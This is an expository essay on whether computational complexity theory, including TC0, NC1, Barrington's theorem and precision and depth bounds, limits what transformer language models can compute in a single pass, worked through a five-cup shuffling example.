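# Whether computational complexity limits how far AI capabilities can scale

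## Where could computational complexity limit an AI system?

Computational complexity theory studies how much time, memory or hardware a problem requires, and how that requirement grows as the problem gets larger. It developed out of work by Alan Turing and others in the 1930s on which problems a machine can solve at all. Aaronson (2011) points out in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that a machine could solve almost every problem people want to solve, given enough time and memory. The open question for most of them is whether the amount required is feasible.

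Researchers have recently applied complexity theory to the neural networks behind language models. Some have proved that a certain kind of network cannot solve a certain problem, whatever its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Whether such limits affect how capable AI systems can become depends a good deal on which part of the system they apply to.

One example is a street game in which a ball lies under one of five cups in a row. Someone shuffles the cups n times, and each shuffle is one of the 120 ways to rearrange them. The player gets the full list of shuffles and must name the cup that hides the ball at the end.

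### What a complexity result states

A complexity result gives the amount of some resource needed as a function of the length of the input, usually written n. For the cups, n is the number of shuffles. A program that stores the ball's position and updates it after each shuffle needs about n steps, plus enough memory for one number between 1 and 5. Theorists care about the rate of growth and ignore constant factors, so a program that takes 3n steps and one that takes 50n steps count as equally fast.

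The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* contrasts two old methods from arithmetic. Euclid's algorithm decides whether two numbers share a factor and needs at most about five divisions per decimal digit, or roughly 2,000 for a pair of 400-digit numbers. Trial division finds the factors of a single number by trying one possible divisor after another. For a 400-digit number, it can require about 10^200 divisions even if it stops at the square root. The inputs are about the same length, but the number of divisions grows in proportion to the number of digits for Euclid's algorithm and exponentially for trial division.

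Theorists mainly distinguish between these kinds of growth. **P** is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps polynomial in n, such as n, n² or n³. **NP** is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, however long it takes to find one. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Complexity* illustrates this with a jigsaw puzzle, which may take a painstaking search to put together but only a glance to check. A problem is **NP-hard** if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so that a fast method for it would yield a fast method for all of them. Planning a tour of many cities within a fixed travel budget is a standard example.

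### Circuits and their classes

Counting steps one at a time suits an ordinary program better than a neural network, which performs many operations at once. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) explains that most of the theory of these networks therefore relies on circuits. A circuit is a set of gates joined by wires, with no loops. Each gate computes a simple function of its input bits, such as AND, OR or NOT. The **size** of a circuit is its number of gates, which measures total work. Its **depth** is the length of the longest path from input to output, which measures how many operations must follow one another. Since a circuit has a fixed number of inputs, a problem needs a family of circuits, one for each input length, and theorists normally require that a simple rule generate them all.

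The cups example shows that a computation's size can grow much faster than its depth. Two successive shuffles can be merged into one, and the result is the same whichever neighbouring pairs are merged first. A machine with enough parallel hardware can therefore merge 1,000 shuffles into 500, those into 250, and so on, until one remains after 10 rounds. The total work is still 999 merges. A million shuffles would take only 20 rounds.

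Four classes matter for what follows.

| Class | Definition | A problem in the class |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Circuits of constant depth and polynomial size, with AND, OR and NOT gates; AND and OR take any number of inputs | Adding two integers |
| TC0 | AC0 with majority gates added, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1, so that a circuit can also count | Sorting; multiplying two integers |
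| NC1 | Circuits of polynomial size with gates of at most two inputs, whose depth grows with the logarithm of n | The five shuffled cups |
| P | A polynomial number of steps on an ordinary computer | Deciding whether two integers share a factor |

Each class contains the one above it, and NP contains P. It is less certain whether the classes differ. Theorists have proved that AC0 is smaller than TC0, since no AC0 circuit family can compute a majority. They have also proved that some problems solvable in exponential time lie outside P. Nobody has proved that TC0 is smaller than NC1, or that P is smaller than NP, although most experts believe both. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that even TC0 and P could still turn out to be equal. Many "impossibility" results about neural networks therefore depend on the unproven assumption that two classes differ.

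The example uses five cups to match the word problem of the group S5, the task of finding the combined effect of a sequence of rearrangements of five objects. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) discusses this problem. David Barrington proved in 1989 that it is complete for NC1, which means that very simple circuits can translate any other NC1 problem into it. His translation produces a list of shuffles whose net effect is either to leave every cup in place or to apply a rotation that moves every cup, so following a single ball is enough to tell which occurred. If constant-depth circuits with majority gates could follow the ball through lists of any length, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class.

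### How a transformer works

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token and its position. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, each with two parts, attention and a feed-forward network.

Attention moves information between positions. From the vector at each position the layer computes three further vectors, a query, a key and a value. To update position i, it compares the query at i with the key at every position j up to and including i, and obtains a score for each:

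score(i, j) = (query_i · key_j) / √d

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. With three positions and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights come out at about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output at position i is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. A layer usually runs several such computations side by side, with different weight matrices, and adds the results to the vector that was there before. The feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately.

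After the last layer, the vector at the final position determines the next token, or a set of probabilities from which the software draws one. The software then appends the new token to the text and runs the network again. Each run is one pass, so a 500-token answer takes 500 passes. Any intermediate tokens the model produces before its answer form a chain of thought, which later passes take as input along with the original question.

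The designers choose the number of layers when they build the model, and that number is the same for a question of ten tokens and a document of a hundred thousand. The amount of work within each layer does grow. One attention computation over 1,000 positions involves 500,500 scores, and over 10,000 positions about 50 million. A longer input therefore makes the computation wider without making it any deeper, which is the pattern of the constant-depth classes AC0 and TC0. (Under a standard assumption about the precision of the numbers, several groups have proved that everything a transformer can decide in one pass lies in TC0.)

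### Three places where a limit can sit

A limit can lie in what the network is able to express, in what training is able to find, or in the problem itself.

Computational complexity could limit what a transformer can express. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no setting of a transformer's weights, even one chosen by hand instead of by training, would let it name the cup hiding the ball in one pass for lists of shuffles of every length, because the number of layers is fixed while the list can grow. This limit applies to one architecture used in one way. The task is far easier if the same network outputs the ball's position after every shuffle, since each pass then handles only one shuffle.

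**Training.** Suitable weights may exist even if training cannot find them. Strobl and colleagues therefore separate expressivity from trainability, and treat expressivity as a precondition of trainability. A version of the game with only two cups shows the gap. Each shuffle either swaps the cups or leaves them alone, so the ball ends up where it began exactly when the number of swaps is even. This is the parity problem, which lies in TC0. The survey by Strobl and colleagues includes a 2022 construction by Chiang and Cholak of transformer weights that compute parity, but it also cites experiments by Bhattamishra and co-workers in which transformers failed to learn parity on strings of 2 to 50 symbols. Aaronson describes a more general worry, which he credits to the mathematician Gil Kalai, that an efficient program for human-level conversation might exist but take exponential resources to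 find.

**The problem.** Some problems are expensive for any machine whatever its design. The cups are not among them. Any one of the n shuffles may change the answer, so every machine has to take in all of them, but beyond that the game is easy, and a child with pencil and paper can play it without error. A transformer that loses track of the ball has met a limit of its own. The tour of many cities is another matter. If P and NP differ, no computer has a method that is both fast and exact for every list of cities, and no amount of extra training or redesign will supply one. Nor is there reason to exempt the brain. Aaronson stresses that the problems complexity theorists call intractable are ones that all experience suggests are at least as hard for people as for computers. (How much this constrains an intelligence far above the human level is a separate dispute.)

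When a model fails at a long multiplication, the cause might be its architecture, poor training data, or the intrinsic difficulty of the task. These explanations are easy to confuse, and each leads to a different forecast. Engineers can change an architecture or a training method but not the problem itself, although they can often settle for an approximate answer or for solving the special cases that come up in practice.

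### Long inputs and worst inputs

Two features of complexity results make them harder to apply than they look.

Most complexity results are asymptotic. They describe how the required resources grow as the input size n increases without limit, and they imply nothing about any particular n. For example, a method that needs 2^n steps takes fewer steps than one that needs 1,000n up to n = 13 (8,192 against 13,000), but takes more from n = 14 onward. The crossover can come much later. Aaronson compares an algorithm that takes 1.00000001^n steps with one that takes n^10000. Theorists class the first as inefficient because it is exponential and the second as efficient because it is polynomial, but the first takes fewer steps until the input is about 31 trillion symbols long. He adds that such growth rates rarely arise in practice, and that polynomial time has matched practical efficiency often enough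 for theorists to rely on it.

For the cups, this means the conditional impossibility result does not cover lists below a certain length. If each layer of a network merged neighbouring pairs of shuffles, ten layers would be enough for 1,024 shuffles. A finite table of answers also exists for any fixed maximum length, though a table for only five shuffles would have about 25 billion entries. Strobl and colleagues accept that many distinctions between complexity classes disappear when input length is capped, but they defend studying unbounded inputs, partly because the lengths that real models accept keep growing.

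Most results also concern the worst case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the running time of a method at size n as the largest number of steps it takes on any input of that size. The average case is the expected number of steps over some distribution of inputs, and it can be much lower. For example, suppose a program looks for a factor of a ten-digit number by trying 2, 3, 4 and so on. Half of all such numbers are even, and a third of the rest are divisible by 3, so the program finishes after at most two divisions for two numbers in three, but it performs nearly 100,000 divisions for a prime close to ten billion.

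Whether worst-case or average-case difficulty matters more depends on who picks the inputs. Cryptographers pick theirs to be hard, and much of modern cryptography rests on the belief that some problems in NP are hard on average as well as in the worst case. Nobody has a good description of the distribution of tasks that people give to an AI system. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computational Complexity Theory*, the worst case is often the more reliable measure of difficulty unless one makes fairly specific assumptions.

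### The two positions

One side in the debate holds that complexity results set real limits on AI. On this view, a network of fixed depth will fail at long chains of dependent steps, and NP-hard problems will stay intractable no matter how much money and hardware are used. People who hold this view think forecasts that extend present trends but ignore these limits are likely to overshoot.

Others accept the theorems but deny that they constrain AI in practice, because real systems handle inputs of limited length, produce intermediate steps, call on other software and seldom need to solve the worst case exactly. They think any limits lie far above human performance, and that data, hardware and cost will slow progress long before complexity does.

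## What can a transformer compute in a single pass?

In *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, Hahn (2019) gave what he describes as the first proofs that transformers cannot solve certain problems. His clearest results concern a simplified network with **hard attention**, in which each position takes information only from the position with the highest score. Ordinary transformers use softmax weights, which theorists call soft attention. Later work found looser limits for soft attention, and most of them rest on unproven assumptions.

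### Hard attention and parity

Hahn proved that no hard-attention transformer computes parity for strings of every length. Given any such transformer, he constructs strings whose parity it gets wrong.

Suppose an adversary may fix a few bits of the input. The adversary picks bits that produce very high scores, so that the attention heads in the first layer attend to them and not to most of the others. Each vector in the first layer then depends on only a few input bits. The adversary repeats this for each later layer. Hahn shows that the adversary can leave 90% of the bits free, or any other fraction below 100%, and still make the output depend on at most c of them, where c does not grow with the length of the string. A long enough string therefore contains a free bit with no influence on the output. Flipping that bit changes the parity but not the output, so the transformer is wrong either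 before or after the flip.

The same argument shows that these networks cannot check whether the brackets in a string match. The argument fails for problems that a single symbol can settle. For example, a head can check whether a string contains only ones by looking for a zero.

Hahn adapted the idea of fixing inputs from a well-known proof that AC0 circuits cannot compute parity. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, other researchers later proved that everything a hard-attention transformer can decide lies in AC0, however precise its numbers are. These results are unconditional because AC0 is known to be smaller than TC0.

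The limits on hard attention do not carry over to soft attention, because softmax gives every position a positive weight, so an adversary cannot make a head ignore a bit completely. A head that gives all positions equal weight computes an average, which for a string of zeros and ones is the number of ones divided by the string's length. Soft attention can therefore count, which AC0 circuits cannot do. Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith (2021), in *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits*, studied an intermediate form called average-hard attention, in which positions that tie for the highest score share the weight equally. They proved that this is enough to decide whether most bits in a string are ones, and they trained transformers that learned to do it.

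A transformer can also compute parity. *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025) gives a three-layer softmax construction whose first layer averages the input bits. The construction outputs a positive number when the count of ones is even and a negative number when it is odd.

Hahn also had a weaker result for soft attention. If 1,000 positions have equal weight, flipping one bit changes the average by 0.001, and the effect shrinks as the string gets longer. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) describes the consequence as falling confidence, meaning that the probability the network assigns to its answer approaches 50% on long strings. Chiang and Cholak's own transformer still answers correctly at every length, and they restored its confidence with layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales each vector.

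### Why a single pass fits in TC0

Soft attention can count, so AC0 is too small to contain it. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that TC0 is large enough if the network has **log precision**, meaning that the number of bits in each of its numbers is proportional to the logarithm of n, the number of input tokens. For example, twenty bits are enough to number a million positions. A vector of such numbers can identify any position in the text, but it cannot store the whole text.

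The proof replaces each part of the transformer with a small circuit and shows that the total depth does not depend on n. It needs two kinds of circuit.

A circuit can use a lookup table to compute any function whose input has c log n bits, where n is the number of tokens and c is a constant. There are only n^c possible inputs, so the circuit can have one AND gate for each input and one OR gate for each output bit to collect the cases in which that bit is 1. With a layer of NOT gates, this has depth 3. The number of gates is polynomial in n but can be large. For 1,024 tokens and 20-bit inputs, the circuit needs about a million AND gates. Multiplying or dividing two short numbers this way is no harder than adding them.

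The second circuit adds n numbers, one from each position. It uses gates that count the ones among their inputs, because the combined input has more than n bits and a lookup table for it would be far too large. A row of these gates with thresholds from 1 to n finds the number of ones in a column of bits in one step, and a fixed number of further steps handles the carries. This circuit has depth s.

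One layer of a transformer then takes five steps:

1. Lookup tables compute the attention score for every pair of positions at once (depth 3).
2. For each position, an adding circuit sums its scores (depth s).
3. Lookup tables divide each score by that sum and multiply the result by the corresponding vector (depth 3).
4. Adding circuits sum these weighted vectors (depth s).
5. Lookup tables apply the feed-forward network to the result (depth 3).

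Each layer adds 9 + 2s to the circuit's depth. Turning tokens into vectors at the start adds another 3, so a transformer with d layers becomes a circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2s)d. For 100 layers, the depth is 903 + 200s, regardless of input length. Because the depth is constant and the number of gates grows polynomially with n, the circuits are in TC0.

The proof relies only on the inputs to the scoring function and the feed-forward network being short, so it still holds if the activation function or the normalisation changes. It also holds if each position is barred from attending to later ones, because the scoring function can assign later positions a weight of zero.

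A single rule must generate the circuits for all input lengths. Without such a rule, someone could build the answer for each length into its circuit, and the family could even "solve" problems that no program can solve. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore proved that a machine with very little memory, proportional to log n, can write out the circuit for any length. Their paper *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) proved a stricter version, in which a machine can answer questions about the circuit's wiring in time proportional to log n. Chiang's *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (2024) extended the stricter version to networks that use far more precise numbers.

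### The five cups and Barrington's theorem

The proof places transformers inside TC0 but does not show which problems are outside it. The argument that tracking the five shuffled cups is outside TC0 depends on Barrington's theorem that the word problem of S5 is complete for NC1.

The theorem also holds for A5, the smaller group of 60 rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce. The theorem's proof translates any NC1 circuit into a list of rearrangements.

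The translation gives each wire in the circuit its own list. Each entry names one input bit and two shuffles, one to perform if the bit is 0 and one if it is 1. If the wire carries a 0, carrying out the whole list must leave every cup where it started. If the wire carries a 1, the result must be a chosen rotation of the cups. Repeating this rotation takes the ball through all five places before it returns to the start.

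An input bit needs one entry. A NOT gate needs only an extra reverse rotation, which a translator can merge into the last entry.

For an AND gate, suppose the list for the first input performs rotation σ when that input is 1, and the list for the second performs rotation τ when that input is 1. The gate's list performs the first list, then the second, then undoes the first, then undoes the second. If either input is 0, that input's list does nothing, so the other list and its reversal cancel out. If both are 1, the net effect is σ, τ, σ reversed, τ reversed, which need not cancel out.

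Suppose σ moves the ball from place 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 5 and 5 to 1, while τ moves it from 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 4, 4 to 2 and 2 to 1. A ball that starts in place 1 moves to 2, back to 1, then to 5 and then to 3. Tracing the other places in the same way gives a net movement of 1 to 3, 3 to 2, 2 to 5, 5 to 4 and 4 to 1. This is again a rotation through all five places, so after relabelling the cups we can use the list as an input to the next gate.

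Each level of AND gates makes the list at most four times as long, so a circuit of depth 10 gives a list of at most about a million shuffles. A circuit of depth c log n gives at most n^(2c) shuffles, which is polynomial in n.

This works only with five or more cups. With four or fewer, nesting the pattern "do A, do B, undo A, undo B" a few times always leaves every cup where it started. Mathematicians call groups with this property solvable, and A5 is the smallest group that isn't solvable.

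This is why TC0 and NC1 would be equal if a log-precision transformer could solve the five cups in one pass at every length. Each entry in Barrington's list depends on a single input bit, so a constant-depth circuit can do the translation. Connecting its output to TC0 circuits for the cups would give a TC0 circuit family for every problem in NC1.

Chiang places the cup game among the regular languages, which are the sets of strings that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise in one reading from left to right. A 1992 theorem by Barrington and others divides these languages into those in a subclass of TC0 whose circuits can count in cycles of a fixed length and those that are complete for NC1. Average-hard attention transformers with suitable position encodings can recognise every language in the first group but, unless TC0 equals NC1, none in the second. The game with four cups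 falls in the first group and the game with five in the second. The obstacle with five cups therefore comes from the way long sequences of shuffles combine, not from a lack of memory, since three bits are enough to store the ball's position.

Chiang notes that a transformer can check whether a logical formula of any length, such as (0 AND NOT 1) OR (NOT 0 AND 1), is properly written, but deciding whether the formula is true is complete for NC1.

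### Harder problems

Many familiar problems are at least as hard as the cups. One is **graph connectivity**, the problem of deciding from a list of who knows whom whether a chain of acquaintances links two particular people. It is complete for L, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory proportional to log n, not counting the memory that holds the input. L contains NC1 and is contained in P.

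Horn satisfiability is a good example for P itself. The problem is to decide whether a set of facts, rules such as "if A and B, then C", and prohibitions such as "not both C and D" can all hold together. A simple program applies the rules until nothing new follows, which may take as many rounds as there are rules. Merrill and Sabharwal list this among the problems that a log-precision transformer cannot solve exactly if TC0 differs from P.

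The permanent of a square table of numbers is even harder to compute. It is the sum of the products from every possible selection of entries that takes exactly one from each row and each column. For a table with 20 rows, that sum has about 2.4 × 10^18 terms. Computing the permanent is complete for #P, a class of counting problems.

| Problem | Complete for | Beyond a single pass at every length if |
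|---|---|---|
| Five shuffled cups; truth of a formula without variables | NC1 | TC0 differs from NC1 |
| Graph connectivity | L | TC0 differs from L |
| Horn satisfiability | P | TC0 differs from P |
| Satisfiability of a formula with variables | NP | TC0 differs from NP |
| Permanent | #P | No assumption needed |

Some assumptions in the table are safer than others. Because L and P both contain NC1, anyone who accepts that TC0 differs from NC1 must also accept the next three assumptions, but the converse does not hold. If TC0 turned out to equal NC1, the argument about the cups would fail, though a transformer could still be unable to solve Horn satisfiability in a single pass.

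Eric Allender proved in 1999 that TC0 circuits obeying the strict, log-time rule cannot compute the permanent. Merrill and Sabharwal's original proof met only the looser rule about memory, so they still had to assume that the classes differ. The later proofs meet the strict rule. Together with Allender's theorem, they imply, without any unproven assumption, that no log-precision transformer computes the permanent in one pass for tables of every size. The result has little bearing on ordinary tasks, because nobody knows an efficient way to compute a large permanent on any machine.

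### How much depends on precision

Real hardware typically stores each number in 16 or 32 bits, whatever the length of the prompt. Transformers become weaker if theorists model this literally, with a constant number of bits and inputs of unlimited length. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that softmax and average-hard attention with constant precision stay within AC0, as hard attention does.

Rounding limits what a transformer can count. If a network kept three decimal places, an equal weight for each of 2,001 positions would round to zero, and the head could no longer average over the whole text. Rounding also makes a sum depend on the order of addition. *Encoder–Decoder Transformers* (Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a limited number format that cannot represent 9, so that (1 + 4) + 5 equals 10 but 1 + (4 + 5) equals 8. If the software always adds numbers in increasing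 order, then after some fixed number of copies of a value, further copies don't change the sum. A network of this kind without position encodings can check whether a text contains exactly five a's, but not whether it contains more a's than b's.

The exact result depends on where the rounding happens. *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders* (2023), by Chiang, Cholak and Anand Pillay, models fixed precision differently and arrives at a different class, described in terms of logic. That class is also strictly smaller than TC0, and it excludes the problem of recognising strings of zeros followed by the same number of ones. Hahn had shown that even hard attention can recognise such strings if its position encodings are precise enough to locate the middle.

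Merrill and colleagues showed that an average-hard attention transformer with exact fractions, which can take more than log n bits to store, can decide any set of strings if its internal functions may be anything that does not lengthen its input too much. One attention step packs the whole input into a single number, and the feed-forward function maps that number to the right answer. The feed-forward function therefore does all the hard computation, and it may be a function that no computer could evaluate. Merrill and colleagues regard this setup as unrealistic.

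Chiang's theorems show that increasing precision alone, while keeping the ordinary feed-forward network, adds much less. A transformer with average-hard attention and no rounding stays in TC0 if its weights are rational and it has no layer normalisation. Its numbers can grow to roughly n^L bits in a network of L layers, but TC0 circuits can still add, multiply and divide numbers of that length. A transformer with softmax attention also stays in TC0 with any polynomial number of bits of precision.

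| Attention | Precision | What one pass can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | Any fractions | Only problems in AC0 |
| Softmax or average-hard | Constant | Only problems in AC0 |
| Softmax or average-hard | Proportional to log n | Only problems in TC0 |
| Softmax | Polynomial in n | Only problems in TC0 |
| Average-hard, ordinary feed-forward networks | Exact fractions | Only problems in TC0 |
| Average-hard, almost unrestricted feed-forward functions | Exact fractions | Everything |

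Chiang concedes that these levels of precision go far beyond what anyone could use. Their value is that they close a loophole. A critic of the original theorem could object that it described a poor approximation of a transformer, and that the exact network might escape the limit. After Chiang's work, an exact softmax network could do so only if the gap between its "yes" and "no" outputs shrank faster than 2 to the power of minus any polynomial in n. (Older proofs that transformers can simulate any computer combine unlimited precision with unlimited intermediate steps, so they do not concern a single pass.)

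### A lower bound without assumptions

The circuit argument shows that a transformer is no stronger than a TC0 circuit, but theorists can prove very little about what TC0 circuits cannot do. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) does not rely on circuits. It considers decoders, the kind of transformer behind nearly all language models, in which each position attends only to itself and earlier positions.

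Their task is a chain of lookups. Imagine a prompt that first lists the currency of every country, then the country of every city, and then the home city of every person. It ends by asking which currency Ana uses. The model has to find Ana's city, then its country, then the currency, but the tables come in the opposite order. While the network processes the currencies, it has no way to know which country will matter, because it cannot look ahead. (The formal task also makes each lookup depend on a further part of the final question.)

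Chen and colleagues prove that a decoder with L layers cannot perform a chain of L lookups on an input of length n unless its width exceeds n^(2^(−4L)). Width here means the number of attention heads times the dimension of each head times the number of bits per number. With one more layer, the required width grows only as a power of log n. The exponent 2^(−4L) is 1/16 for one layer and 1/256 for two, so the theorem restricts only networks that are very narrow compared with the length of their input.

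The proof models the pass as a conversation between players. Each table belongs to a different player, and another player holds the final question. The players exchange one round of messages for each layer. In each round, players with later parts of the prompt send what they know to the players with earlier parts, who then reply. The network's width limits the length of the replies. The earlier players then forget what they were sent, just as the vectors for earlier tokens in a decoder contain no information about later tokens.

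The proof fixes the messages round by round and tracks a large set of possible tables that would all have produced the same replies. The first table in the prompt is by far the longest, so short replies can reveal only a small part of it. After L rounds, two versions of that table remain that differ in the entry that the question is about. The last player has received the same messages in both cases and must give the same answer, which is wrong in one of them.

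This argument is based on how much information passes between parts of the prompt. It does not limit what a feed-forward network can compute from the information it receives, and the theorem would hold even if TC0 turned out to equal P.

It is also a weaker kind of limit than the one for the cups. For every number of layers there is a chain of lookups that is too long, but an extra layer always deals with that chain. The conditional result about the cups says that no fixed number of layers is enough for one particular problem. (The chain of lookups is also easy for a one-layer decoder that writes down each intermediate result.)

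The proof relies on decoders being unable to look ahead. An encoder, in which every position can attend to every other, can merge neighbouring tables in pairs and needs only about log L layers for the same task. Chen and colleagues show that proving a comparable lower bound for encoders would imply a breakthrough in circuit complexity. The best known lower bounds for TC0 circuits are only slightly above n wires, whereas a circuit that imitates a single attention layer already uses at least about n².

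### Which bounds are exact

An upper bound such as "only problems in TC0" doesn't show whether a transformer can solve all of those problems or just a few. Transformers with hard attention cannot solve some problems in AC0, according to Kolaitis and Sengupta. They call the bounds for constant and logarithmic precision "essentially tight". If the dimension of the vectors can grow polynomially with the input, constant precision is enough to solve every problem in AC0, and logarithmic precision is enough for every problem in TC0.

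That is a demanding condition. In a transformer of fixed width, each attention head computes about n² scores per layer, while a TC0 circuit may have n^10 gates, so something in the transformer has to grow to simulate the circuit. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) lengthens the prompt instead of the vectors, adding blank tokens that give the network more positions to work with. It proves that padded transformers of constant depth can simulate every TC0 circuit family whose circuits a machine with logarithmic memory can write out. Its construction refers to each position with two numbers, where an earlier construction needed about log n.

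Merrill and Sabharwal had already found a partial converse in which the network does not have to grow. For any fixed depth, they construct a transformer that reads an input and a description of a threshold circuit of that depth, then computes the circuit's output on that input. A single transformer can therefore solve many different TC0 problems if the prompt describes the right circuit.

Researchers have found exact answers for some narrower models. Ahvonen and colleagues prove that whether an encoder–decoder transformer with ordinary floating-point numbers, soft attention and no position encodings accepts a text depends only on how many times each token occurs, up to some fixed maximum. They also prove that such transformers can implement every rule of that form. The two converses that reach all of TC0 do not apply to a log-precision transformer of fixed width with an unpadded prompt, so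 they do not settle which TC0 problems it can solve.

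## Do these bounds bind at the sizes models actually have?

The theorem about the five cups concerns lists of unlimited length, but every real model has a maximum input length. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion weights, accepts up to 128,000 tokens. The newer open models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) accept up to a million. Whether the theorem limits models like these depends on the input length at which failure becomes certain.

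### Twenty rounds for a million shuffles

If every token in the prompt is one shuffle, merging neighbouring pairs would reduce a full Llama 3.1 405B prompt to a single shuffle in 17 rounds. The model has 126 layers, or about seven per round. A full DeepSeek-V4-Pro prompt would take 20 rounds, and that model has 61 layers, or about three per round.

The circuits in the TC0 proof allow far longer lists of shuffles than this. The proof turns a 100-layer transformer into a circuit with a depth of at least 903. Each merge takes in two shuffles of 7 bits each, so a lookup table of depth 3 can perform it. A circuit of depth 903 could therefore fit 301 merges in a row, enough to combine 2^301 shuffles, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. So the TC0 result does not rule out a 100-layer transformer that can combine any list of shuffles short enough to fit in a prompt.

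It is a separate matter whether a transformer can do the merging with the layers it has. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, studied transformers whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length n. Their network repeats a block of eight layers log₂ n times, rounded up, and then runs nine final layers. They proved that such a network can recognise any regular language, which includes the cup game, with the same weights at every length. Much of each block works out which positions take part in the current round. If every layer has its own weights, this bookkeeping becomes cheaper, and the network needs only

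layers = 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. A million shuffles would take 85 layers. (The paper's introduction states that 32 layers can handle strings of length 107 and 80 layers strings of length 440,000. The formula requires one more layer in each case.)

Merrill and Sabharwal also measured how much depth networks need when they have to learn the task. They trained ordinary transformers on 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 shuffles, using the 60 rearrangements in A5, and the networks had to output the combined effect after every shuffle. For each network they recorded the last position at which accuracy was still at least 95%, and they kept the best result among several training runs. With the width fixed at 512 and between 6 and 24 layers, the results fit the line

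layers = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8

so doubling the length of the list costs about five layers.

| Layers | Model with this depth | Shuffles the construction can handle | Shuffles according to the measured trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | Deepest network in the experiment | 16 | About 310 |
| 32 | Smallest Llama 3.1 model | 64 | About 1,000 |
| 61 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 16,384 | About 65,000 |
| 80 | Llama 3.1 70B | 262,144 | About 1 million |
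| 126 | Llama 3.1 405B | About 1.1 billion | About 780 million |

The last four figures in the right-hand column are rough at best, because they are extrapolated from seven depths and from lists of at most 1,024 shuffles. They also describe networks that only track shuffles. Even so, the table shows that depth is a practical concern for some models. The smallest Llama 3.1 model, which has 32 layers, accepts the same 128,000 tokens as the largest, but its estimated reach is 1,000 shuffles or fewer in both columns. Neither figure is an upper limit, though, and no theorem rules out a 32-layer network that can track more.

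Extra width helps much less. With six layers and widths from 128 to 1,024, each doubling of the width added only about seven shuffles. If that trend continued, a six-layer network would need a width of more than 10^43 to follow 1,000 shuffles. This is consistent with the theory in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, which explains that more width and precision give a constant-depth network more room to store intermediate values but do not let it perform fundamentally more powerful computations.

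### When the shortcut is expensive or missing

Merrill and Sabharwal found a similar shortcut for graph connectivity. In the acquaintance example, the network first marks every pair who know each other. In each round after that, it marks a pair if some third person is already marked with both of them. The longest chain it can detect doubles each round, so seven rounds are enough for 128 people. Each round takes two layers, and the whole computation takes 2⌈log₂ n⌉ + 18 layers for n people, or 32 layers for 128.

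Prompt length limits this construction long before the number of layers does. It needs one blank token for every combination of three people, or about 2.1 million tokens for a group of 128. A million-token prompt has room for only 99 people. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that 80 layers would be enough for 2.1 billion vertices and call such limits "practically unbounded", but that many vertices would need about 10^28 blank tokens. A construction that needs fewer tokens may exist.

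Some problems, such as Horn satisfiability with its if-then rules, have no known shortcut. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that networks of logarithmic depth cannot solve Horn satisfiability in general unless P equals NC, which most theorists doubt. NC is the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve with a depth that grows as some power of log n. If Llama 3.1 405B used one layer for each round of deductions, it would have to stop after 126 rounds, and a few hundred rules can require more. However, nobody has proved that a network of the same depth couldn't solve such a set with a better method, so this is a reason to expect trouble at practical sizes, not a bound.

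### Composing two functions in one layer

A different kind of theorem does give a number. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, consider a prompt that lists the mother of each person, then the profession of each mother, and finally asks for the profession of John's mother. Mathematicians call this composing two functions, because the output of the first lookup is the input to the second. Peng and colleagues prove that a single attention layer cannot always answer correctly at the position of the word "John" if

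n log₂ n > H(d + 1)p

where n is the number of entries in each list, H is the number of attention heads, d is the length of the vector that each head outputs, and p is the number of bits in each number. The theorem needs no unproven assumption.

The proof counts the information that can reach the word "John" from the list of professions. Each head supplies a weighted sum of vectors, which consists of d numbers, and one more number for the total of the weights. At p bits per number, H heads supply H(d + 1)p bits. The weights depend on the word "John" but not on his mother's name, which the layer has not found yet, so those bits would have to record the profession of every woman on the list.

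With n women and n professions, there are n^n possible lists of professions, and telling them apart takes n log₂ n bits. With four of each, there are 256 lists. A 7-bit summary has only 128 values, so at least two lists must share a value. Those two lists differ in at least one woman's profession. If she is John's mother, the layer gives the same answer for both lists and gets one wrong.

Llama 3.1 405B has 128 heads in each layer, each with an output of length 128, according to *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026). For precision, we can take the 16-bit format in which *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) ran a smaller Llama 3 model. This gives

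128 × 129 × 16 = 264,192 bits

or about 33 kilobytes. The quantity n log₂ n passes this figure when n is about 18,600. With 32-bit numbers the threshold would be about 35,000.

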